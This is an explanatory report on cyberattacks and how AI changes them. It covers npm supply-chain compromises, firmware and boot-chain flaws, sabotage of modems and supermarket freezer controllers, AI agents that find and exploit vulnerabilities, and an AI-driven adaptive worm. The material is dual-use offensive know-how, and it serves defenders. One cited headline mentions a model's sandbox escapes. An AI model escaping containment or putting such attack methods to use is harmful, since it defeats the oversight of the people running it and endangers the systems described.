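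Attackers who infect a developer's computer do not always reach the company's customers. In May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

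By November, a campaign linked to North Korea had poisoned more than 7,600 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). That is more than ChainDrop's 444 packages, but the campaign didn't necessarily reach more victims, because many repositories have hardly any users.

### How much depends on a few maintainers

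Saayman was worth two weeks of an attacker's time because so many programs use his library. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, measured how many maintainers have that much reach by mapping the dependencies among all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. They counted a package as within a maintainer's reach if it depended on that person's code, directly or through other packages. Twenty maintainers, about one in 10,000, could together reach more than half of npm, and 391 could each reach more than 10,000 packages. Anyone installing an average package was trusting about 40 maintainers.

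Someone who hijacked those 20 accounts would not have infected half of npm immediately, because many projects fix the exact version of each package they use and ignore new releases until a developer updates the list. The figure also counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a package that thousands of companies run. However, the researchers built their group by repeatedly adding the account that extended its reach most. This shortcut can miss the best combination, so a different 20 might have reached even more of npm.

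The newest studies measure packages and flaws instead of maintainers, so they can't show whether the number is still 20. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) modeled PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and found that 0.10% of packages accounted for about 80% of the effect that changes in maintenance had on the rest. Even a small group of packages can have many maintainers, though. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found that 21.6% of nearly 1.08 million npm packages had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. Seven vulnerabilities made up a quarter of all the cases.

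Concentration also lets defenders focus on protecting a small number of people. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts.

### What AI changes

In August 2026, Amazon said that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Amazon also linked four npm attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*). Better-disguised malware may go undetected for longer, but we can't tell from Amazon's statement how many more victims it reaches.

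ChainDrop changed project settings so that its malicious code would run again whenever a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or started a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the version Unit 42 examined, only the VS Code route worked, because a file needed for the Claude Code route was missing. Both routes used ordinary settings that run a command, so neither involved fooling an AI model.

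AI software is part of the supply chain too. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call AI models from many companies. The attackers also used the tokens to approve the releases, which shows that requiring approval gives little protection when attackers can grant it themselves.

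AI may also make impersonation easier, but this is harder to document. Saayman's account does not mention AI. He wrote that the attackers had cloned the founder's likeness, which could mean an AI-generated video or copied photographs. A language model could write the chat messages for a fake company. It could also produce years of useful contributions like Jia Tan's, perhaps to dozens of projects at once. None of the investigations described here identified a contributor run by AI.

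Attackers could also reach victims through coding agents that install packages without being asked. An agent with access to a command line may add a package to finish its task, and the package's scripts then run with the agent's permissions. Language models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so an attacker could publish malware under a name that a model has invented and wait for someone to install it. But the npm worms spread without these methods, because developers and automated systems already install a lot of code that nobody has read.

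Agents also rely on tools that can change without notice. Many connect to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the protocol's registry does not keep versions of the tools' definitions. An attacker who took over a tool could therefore change what it does without users seeing a new version number.

AI may help attackers most after they have broken in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents will explore each compromised system, find what is valuable and adapt the attack to the victim, all at little extra cost. If that is right, an attacker with a way into 18,000 networks would no longer have to stop at about 100 for lack of skilled people. Each additional victim would still increase the risk of getting caught, which would restrain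 a spy who wants to stay for months, but not an attacker who wants to do all the damage in a day, as those behind NotPetya did.

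## Why are flaws in firmware and industrial controllers harder to repair?

Maersk recovered from NotPetya by reinstalling the software on tens of thousands of computers, which worked because the malware was on their disks. Reinstalling Windows doesn't remove malware or fix flaws in the firmware, which is stored in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. Fixing a flaw there requires new firmware from the device's maker, and makers no longer write any for many older devices.

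### How a computer checks itself as it starts

A modern PC starts in stages, and each stage checks the next one before handing over control.

1. The processor runs a small program that its manufacturer built into the chip. On many PCs, this program checks the first part of the firmware against a key whose fingerprint the device maker has burned permanently into the hardware.
2. The firmware sets up the memory, screen and disks, then looks for the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system.
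3. Secure Boot, which is part of the firmware, checks the boot loader's signature against a list of approved keys and a list of forbidden keys and files. The computer stores both lists alongside the firmware.
4. The boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks its drivers.

Each boot stage can only be as trustworthy as the stages before it, because malicious code in the firmware can skip the signature check on the kernel or alter the kernel after it passes.

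The Platform Key, which normally belongs to the device maker, is the highest authority over the lists. Its holder decides who may change them, usually Microsoft and the maker itself. Anyone with the secret half of the key can therefore make the computer accept any boot loader.

Patching a boot loader doesn't fully solve the problem, because the old version still has a valid signature. BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling in 2022, exploited this. Microsoft had already patched the flaw it used, but BlackLotus installed a copy of the old boot loader, and Secure Boot accepted it. Microsoft could stop this by adding the old version to Secure Boot's forbidden list, but then any computer or recovery disc that still relied on that version would not start. Microsoft began blocking it in phases in 2023, and at first administrators had to turn the change on themselves.

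### One supplier's code in many brands

Microsoft can send a Windows patch straight to the owner of a PC, but a firmware patch passes through several companies first. Chip makers such as Intel and AMD supply the code that starts their chips. Three companies, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, build most PC firmware around that code, and device makers adapt the result to each model. A fix follows the same route, so each device maker has to add it to its own version, test it on every affected model and publish it. The owner then has to install it, and may hesitate because an update that fails halfway can leave the machine unable to start.

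In December 2023, the security company Binarly disclosed about two dozen flaws, which it named LogoFAIL, in the code that all three firmware companies used to display the manufacturer's logo during start-up. An attacker with administrator rights could replace the logo with a specially made image, and on the next start the firmware would run code hidden inside it before Secure Boot had checked the operating system. Like CrowdStrike's detection rules, the image was data, so it got less scrutiny than a program would have. Hundreds of models from many brands were affected, but many Dell machines that contained the faulty code were safe because Dell didn't let users change the logo.

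About a year later, researchers found a program called Bootkitty that used one of the LogoFAIL flaws to run malicious code on Linux computers. South Korean students had made it as part of a training course. It still worked on some Lenovo, Acer and HP machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

In July 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, a flaw caused by test keys shared across many devices. AMI had created these Platform Keys, labelled them "DO NOT TRUST" and expected device makers to replace them. Over about twelve years, makers shipped nearly 900 models with the test keys still in place. Someone had also posted the private half of one key on GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. That key worked on more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro.

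An attacker generally needs administrator rights on a computer, or physical access to it, to exploit LogoFAIL or PKfail. These flaws help an attacker stay on the machine, and would add little to an attack meant only to erase the disk.

The flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, was more serious because it let attackers skip the login. MegaRAC is firmware for baseboard management controllers, small separate computers inside servers that let administrators restart or reinstall a server remotely, even when it is switched off. Many server brands use it. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed that anyone who could reach an affected controller over the network could use the flaw to install malware, force the server to restart endlessly or damage its firmware so badly that it would not start again. Eclypsium found about 1,000 controllers exposed to the internet, and an attacker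 already inside a company's network could have reached others.

AMI had a patch ready, but it does not sell the servers, so each server brand had to produce its own update. In June, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first flaw in a management controller to be listed. CISA did not say who the attackers were or how many servers they had reached.

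### The certificates that expired in 2026

Even a planned key replacement depends on this chain of companies. Most Windows PCs relied on Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that expired in June and October 2026. A PC without the 2023 replacements can still start, because firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. The PC also still receives ordinary Windows updates, but it cannot accept Microsoft's newer boot loaders or additions to the forbidden list, so its start-up protection becomes increasingly outdated.

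Microsoft distributed the new certificates in stages through Windows updates, starting with models on which earlier installations had succeeded. One part of the change needed a signature made with the device maker's Platform Key, and some models needed new firmware first. PCs whose makers had closed or ended support were therefore the hardest to update. The risk is that PCs without the new certificates will stay vulnerable to future malware like BlackLotus, with no on-screen warning for their owners. The expiry was never likely to cause a sudden outage like CrowdStrike's.

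### How attackers disabled Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, satellite modems on KA-SAT, a network run by the American company Viasat, began to go offline across Europe. By Viasat's account, the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access system and reached the part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. They then sent genuine management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, which overwrote data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect. The security company SentinelOne later found a wiping program that it believed the attackers had used, and Viasat said this was consistent with its findings.

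Viasat then had the same problem as CrowdStrike's customers, because the attack had cut off the channel that would have carried the repair. It shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia and said the attack was aimed at Ukraine.

The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. Enercon, a German manufacturer, lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe because they communicated through KA-SAT. The turbines, which had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, kept generating electricity automatically. Enercon had reconnected about 95% of them by late April, roughly two months after the attack.

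On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, attackers directly targeted energy equipment at more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* says they got in through vulnerable internet-connected devices, erased data and damaged the units that let operators control equipment remotely. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes that publicly reported attacks had rarely hit both office computers and physical industrial equipment. Poland's power and heat supplies continued.

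In both cases, operators lost the ability to monitor and control equipment that could run without them. That is much less harmful than a blackout, but it means operators can't notice a fault from the control room or respond to one quickly.

### The attacks on supermarket freezers

An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that runs physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and freezers. A supermarket's refrigeration controller, for example, controls the temperature and the timing of defrosts, which briefly warm the coils to melt the ice. Many controllers have a web page where technicians can change these settings remotely.

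On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers used the internet to get into refrigeration controllers across France and change their defrost settings. At an Intermarché store in Gradignan, the defrost cycle reportedly lasted eight hours and the temperature rose to about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). Most were large-chain stores, but they also included butchers and a slaughterhouse. The attack caused at least 15 fires, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from the French government's cybersecurity and intelligence agencies. Martin's *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers*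 (2026) reports estimated losses in the tens of millions of euros.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, urged operators to disconnect exposed controllers or restrict access to them. Three weeks later, attackers struck again in much the same way, mostly outside France. *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) described overheated fridges in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and elsewhere, and the number of affected countries eventually reached at least 11. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* reports that attackers set cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service to heat to 110°C. Staff intervened, and DomainTools Investigations credits separate temperature monitoring with saving the stored products.

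Security companies disagree about how the attackers got in. DomainTools Investigations blames unchanged default passwords and calls the method trivial. Sekoia, which had set up decoy devices to record attacks, says the attackers exploited unpatched Danfoss controllers. Copeland, another manufacturer, acknowledged a vulnerability in a discontinued generation of its controllers. Both explanations could be right, since the attacks hit several brands. The difference matters for repair because an owner can change a password in a minute but cannot write a patch for a product its maker has abandoned.

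Martin reports that the affected Danfoss and Copeland devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. The head of Sabcobel, a Belgian installation company, said its affected units needed physical modifications as well as new software. Sabcobel sent out technicians from one in the morning, and it knew of only about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. The work would have taken far longer if most of those units had been affected.

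European law does not yet make manufacturers fix such products. The Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report attacks on discontinued devices, and from December 2027 they will have to support new products for a period that reflects their expected lifetime. But the law may also have encouraged Danfoss to end support for older ones. In an October 2025 newsletter, the company told customers that it was enforcing a hard end of service for several old product lines. One reason it gave was that continued support would bring new legal obligations to maintain security updates. Danfoss knew that attackers were interested in its controllers, because the same newsletter described earlier attacks through them on supermarkets in Russia and on 40 stores in Israel.

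On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. CERT-FR says the attackers used the same infrastructure to scan Schneider Electric industrial equipment in the same period, with techniques the unit had been using since at least April. Investigators also found traces of Farsi and the use of FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but this evidence is weaker because someone else could have planted the Farsi and FOFA isn't exclusive to Iran. Outsiders have not been able to check the evidence, and Iran had not responded by the evening of 9 November, according to Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*.

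France did not attribute the November attacks to anyone. Two pro-Russian groups published a video claiming responsibility for the supermarket attacks, but it contained only information that was already public. Romania's national cybersecurity director said he did not suspect a state.

Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either wave. Belgium's cybersecurity agency said in November that it did not know whether AI was used, and CERT-FR does not mention AI. CERT-FR reports that Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for finding, entering and controlling several brands of industrial equipment since at least June 2024. The controllers were on the open internet and accepted the same commands, so ordinary automation was probably enough to attack 700 sites in a night, and AI would have helped little.

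### What AI agents find in firmware

AI could matter more for devices that are harder to break into. Makers rarely publish their firmware's source code, so researchers have had to work out what the firmware does from the processor's instructions, which is slow and takes expertise. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, 2026) gave this work to AI agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the firmware of small devices already in use.

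The agents first identified open-source code inside the firmware, such as the parts that handle network connections. They then looked up known vulnerabilities in that code and checked whether the device still had them. This search is productive because device makers often copy a version of an open-source project and then fail to keep up with its security fixes. The agents also looked for new flaws in the source code and checked whether the device could run the faulty part. Bajaj and colleagues say they found vulnerabilities this way, but they do not say how many or name the products, whose makers are still dealing with the findings.

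The agents were much less reliable when the researchers simply asked them to find flaws. One agent saw blank encryption keys in some Bluetooth code and reported a vulnerability. It withdrew the claim only after the researchers had it test the device. The captured traffic showed that the connection was not encrypted and that the device was not using the code with the blank keys.

Such tests need equipment. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended particular models. People also had to handle the devices while the agent worked. Physical tests are slow and limited by how many devices are available. Researchers can sometimes avoid them by emulating a device, which means imitating its hardware in software so that the firmware runs on an ordinary computer, but setting up an emulation takes a lot of work.

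Bajaj and colleagues ran into similar difficulties with Windows drivers, most of which also come without source code. The models were ineffective on raw machine code, so the researchers first ran it through a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into something closer to source code. The agents found several vulnerabilities in drivers from Microsoft and other companies, but most of the flaws they reported were false alarms. The researchers discarded many of these with a tool that works out mathematically which inputs could reach a given piece of code, but a person still had to examine the remaining reports.

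But missing source code is becoming less of an obstacle. The team also found a real flaw in one of Apple's closed-source drivers. Once, when the decompiler was not running, the agent switched to a more basic tool without being told to and still found problems. These tests used general-purpose models, and Bajaj and colleagues note that others, such as Mythos and Fable 5, are more specialised in security. The specialised models would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would still need a device or a good emulation to test on.

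An attacker needs only one test device, perhaps second-hand, to develop an exploit that works on every identical model. A defender with the same AI agent can find the same flaw, but the device maker still has to release a fix, and the fix has to reach each owner. Makers no longer release fixes for discontinued controllers. Every flaw that researchers find in such a controller's old open-source code makes it easier to attack, and its owner can only disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

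## How well can AI find flaws and turn them into working exploits?

The agents that searched firmware raised many false alarms, and some could only check their ideas once somebody connected a real device. Most software is easier to search because it runs on an ordinary computer, where an agent can run the program and test its ideas directly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities this way and had written working exploits for some of them, which earlier models could rarely do.

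### How the search works

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, which it tests by running the program. For example, it might suspect that a very long name would overflow the space reserved for it, and enter one to check. If nothing goes wrong, it revises the hypothesis or moves on. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and supplies an input that triggers it.

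The researchers give each copy of the model a different file, because copies given the same request would keep finding the same flaws. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles data from the internet might get a 5. The search starts with the highest-scoring files. Finally, another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

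Memory errors suit this loop because a program can check whether one has happened. Much critical software is written in C or C++, which let code read or write outside the memory reserved for its data. A crash detector called AddressSanitizer stops the running program when this happens. If the model's input sets off the detector, the error is real, even if the model has explained it badly. Anthropic's researchers sent 112 flaws found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all were genuine.

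Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rising From the Ashes* that exploits, too, are hard to build but easy to check, so an agent can keep trying until one works.

Flaws in a program's logic are harder to confirm. A login page that lets someone in without a password doesn't crash, so the checker has to know what the page is supposed to do. Mythos Preview found such flaws too, including ways around passwords and two-factor codes, but the researchers had no equally reliable way to verify them.

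Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports to check its severity ratings. Their rating matched the model's in 89% of the reports and was within one level in 98%. The researchers sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so the sample wasn't random. A severity rating also doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaw.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

One of the flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. It was 27 years old and came from several conditions that were harmless on their own.

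Computers send data over the internet in numbered pieces, some of which get lost. The receiver reports which ranges have arrived so that the sender can resend only what is missing. A sender running OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A new report can remove a gap that has been filled, or add one to the end of the list.

OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but didn't check the start. This rarely mattered, because a range that starts too early normally has the same effect as one that starts in the right place. The code also couldn't handle a report that removed the only gap on the list and added a new one, because it would try to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted. That seemed impossible, because the range would have to start both before the gap and after everything received so far.

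The numbers that mark positions in the data wrap round to the beginning when they get too large, like the mileage counter on an old car. OpenBSD's way of comparing them works only for positions that are fairly close together, as real ones always are. But OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose a start so far away that OpenBSD placed it both before the gap and after everything received. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap, try to attach the new entry to nothing, and crash.

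Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly but could not take control of it. Similarly, a missing check in CrowdStrike's sensor did no harm until the wrong data arrived, though that took only months.

The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The researchers ran the search on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000. The total is a better guide to the cost of a similar discovery, since this was the most serious flaw in the batch. The same money also paid for several dozen other findings, at an average of no more than several hundred dollars each. People then had to check the reports, which takes more time and money.

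### From a crash to control

Crashing a program is often much easier than taking control of it. To take control, an attacker has to use a flaw to make the program run the attacker's instructions, and modern systems have several defences against this. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never turned them into working exploits.

The researchers compared the two models on flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had already patched these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Many of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same flaw.

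The test also left out defences including Firefox's sandbox, which stops a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed at least one more vulnerability to escape the sandbox. In separate work on browsers, the researchers and the model combined several flaws into a web page that gave an attacker access to the kernel of a visitor's computer.

Another test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually feeds them random inputs to trigger crashes, so the easiest flaws had probably already been fixed. The models had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

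Ten successes in 7,000 is one in 700, and only about one crash in 60 gave full control. But an attacker could keep trying and return to the most promising crashes.

Results on individual programs varied just as much:

| Target | What Mythos Preview found | Did it produce a working exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, over the network | A way to crash the machine | Yes, but only to crash it |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw that writes a few bytes in the wrong place | No, and the researchers think it would be difficult |
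| Software that separates cloud customers sharing a computer | A way for one customer to write to the host's memory | No |
| Linux, over the network | Several memory errors | No, even after several thousand scans |
| Linux, from an ordinary user's account | Sets of two to four flaws that work together | Yes, nearly a dozen times, with full control |
| FreeBSD, over the internet | A 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service | Yes, with full control |

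Linux held up better against attacks from outside because of its layered defences. One of them loads the kernel at a random place in memory each time the computer starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where the kernel is. This is much like the automatic diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended. From an ordinary user's account, Mythos Preview could use one flaw to find the address and another to overwrite what was there, but it did not manage this over the network.

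Mythos Preview found an overflow flaw in FreeBSD and wrote an exploit for it within hours, with no human help after the first request. FreeBSD always loaded its kernel at the same address, and its guard against this kind of overflow didn't cover the faulty code. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences may lose much of their value if they only make an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, including random addresses, to remain useful.

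The researchers also gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws, or N-days. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two that Anthropic published need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off, and they work only on machines that lack patches released over a year ago, though many hospitals have such machines.

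Anthropic's researchers chose what to search, and they concentrated on memory errors partly because they knew that kind of flaw best. The success rates therefore may not carry over to other kinds of software. The researchers also could not describe most of their findings, because suppliers had patched fewer than 1% of them by April.

### Windows components without source code

Anthropic's detailed examples mostly come from open-source programs, but hospitals also depend on commercial software whose source code is secret. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents could search Windows components for flaws using only the machine code that Microsoft ships. Their system, SLYP, gives a general-purpose language model a decompiler and other tools for exploring the code. The system can also run test programs under a debugger, which records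 where a component fails.

SLYP found 39 zero-days, 31 of them in Windows services and 8 in kernel drivers. The researchers reported them all to Microsoft and received $203,000 in rewards.

Their main test covered 20 components in ten services. They preferred services that other researchers had not explored and that a program with few privileges could reach, which would make new flaws easier to find. They also told the agents to look for a timing error in which two requests arrive together and one releases a piece of memory that the other is still using.

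SLYP found all 64 vulnerable functions, raising two false alarms with GPT-5.4 and four with Opus 4.6. A conventional scanner found at most 35, with 216 false alarms. But the 64 included only functions in which at least one of the agents or an outside researcher had found a flaw, so flaws that everyone missed did not count against SLYP.

Confirming the flaws was harder than finding them. With Opus 4.6, SLYP triggered a crash in 27 of 40 cases. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary coding agents confirmed none, but when the researchers gave them SLYP's tools without changing the models, they confirmed 26 and 22 respectively.

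These confirmed cases were crashes, and SLYP did not build exploits that took control. The researchers had also switched on a Windows setting that makes memory errors show up at once, and an attacker could not count on it being on. All 39 flaws are relevant to an attacker who is already running code on the machine and wants more privileges. They would help someone who had tricked a hospital receptionist into opening a malicious file, but would not provide that first access to the hospital's computers from outside.

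### Results from late 2026

Newer models have overtaken those in both studies. In September, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on tests including OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further improvement in November.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest of AISI's 95 short security challenges,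 some of which involve writing exploits for memory errors.

Those challenges were all designed to be solvable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test closer to a real attack, on a simulated company network with strong security controls where AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

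The fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The price of the successful OpenBSD run was misleading because the flaw turned up in only one run out of a thousand. None of the Zero Energy runs failed, so $50 is much closer to the real cost of a break-in, though slower runs may have cost more.

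Real companies would still be harder to attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Five hours could be long enough for a good team to notice an intruder, though many small hospitals have nobody watching at night. Breaking into a network can also involve weak settings and stolen passwords, so the result measures more than skill at writing exploits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

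AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so the public versions would probably do worse. Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while only approved organisations can use Mythos for security work. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Even with its safeguards, the September version of Fable let any user search source code for vulnerabilities.

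Safeguards offer less protection on downloadable models, because attackers can remove them. AISI found that the best downloadable model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. On short tasks, it was about as good as Opus 4.6, which could find serious flaws but seldom exploit them. If the gap stays that small, attackers will soon have a downloadable model that can do both.

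### Why obscure software becomes worth attacking

Most of the programs in these tests have millions of users, and attackers have traditionally concentrated on such programs too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why with a simple formula for attackers who want money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit

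The effort needed to attack a program depends only weakly on how many people use it. An attacker has to understand the program before breaking it, however many users it has. Popular programs tend to be better protected, but attacking a program with 10 million users doesn't take a thousand times as much work as attacking one with 10,000 users.

Suppose each victim is worth $1 on average and an exploit costs $5,000. Attacking a program with 1,000 users would lose $4,000. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $200, the same attack makes $800. Even an unreliable AI could reach that cost. If each attempt costs $20 and one in ten works, each working exploit costs $200 on average.

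The 2025 study tested this idea on 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read their code cost $270 in total, and the model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them highly severe. That is $90 per highly severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged that such attacks would not yet be profitable, partly because even companies with millions of users were offering an average reward of only $501 for a flaw of the same type.

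Two of the obstacles have since shrunk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not write exploits to test its own reports, but Mythos Preview could. Weaker models have also become useful. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model that Lee and colleagues tried with SLYP, found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions, which was still more than the conventional scanner found. These results make it more likely that attacks on obscure software are now profitable, but the evidence is indirect because neither result measures an attacker's profit.

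Zhuo and colleagues make a similar economic argument and add that attackers can use a neglected device or niche web service to reach something more valuable. For example, a hospital's little-known booking program may be worth attacking if it connects to the patient records, even if it holds no valuable data itself.

Some obscure software will remain hard to attack because the search loop has to run a copy of it. Anyone can download a browser extension, but attackers may struggle to get a scheduling system that its supplier sells only to hospitals. Popular programs also remain more profitable to attack, so an attacker with a limited budget might still start with them. But attackers who want disruption may not care about profit, as the attacks on discontinued freezer controllers suggest.

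Even so, a hospital that chooses an uncommon program can no longer assume that attackers will ignore that program. The program's developer could use AI to find the flaws first, but may not have the time or interest to fix them. The researchers who tested the Chrome extensions reported each confirmed flaw to the extension's developer. One developer replied and fixed the flaw, and the others did not respond.

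## Can an AI-driven attack spread by itself across different systems?

AI has made obscure software easier to attack, but an attacker who runs each attack separately still has to put effort into every victim. A worm avoids most of that effort, because each infected machine goes on to infect others. Until recently, a worm could only use the flaws its maker had prepared it for. In May 2017, for example, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The exploit failed on machines that had the patch, and the worm could not look for another way in. The outbreak slowed within hours, after the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm checked before running.

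### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose that an infected computer attacks 20 others before somebody disconnects it. If 10% of computers lack the patch, it infects two of them, so the reproduction number is 2. Those two infect four, the four infect eight, and the tenth round adds 1,024 computers. If owners install the patch until only 4% of computers lack it, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. If 100 computers are infected at that point, they infect 80 more, which infect 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 computers in total.

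Owners can therefore stop a worm like WannaCry without patching every machine. In this example, they only have to get the unpatched share below 5%.

A worm that could exploit many flaws would be much harder to stop by patching. If ten unrelated flaws are each present on 4% of computers, about a third of computers have at least one of them. A worm that could use any of the ten would have a reproduction number of almost 7, and patching one flaw everywhere would only lower it to about 6. A slow worm would also spread less, because it attacks fewer machines before somebody disconnects the one it is on.

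### A worm that plans each attack

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to devise an attack for each machine it reaches. The researchers released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, and gave it no help once a run had started. The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices such as a camera and a printer. The model was an open-weight (downloadable) one from 2025 that fitted on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

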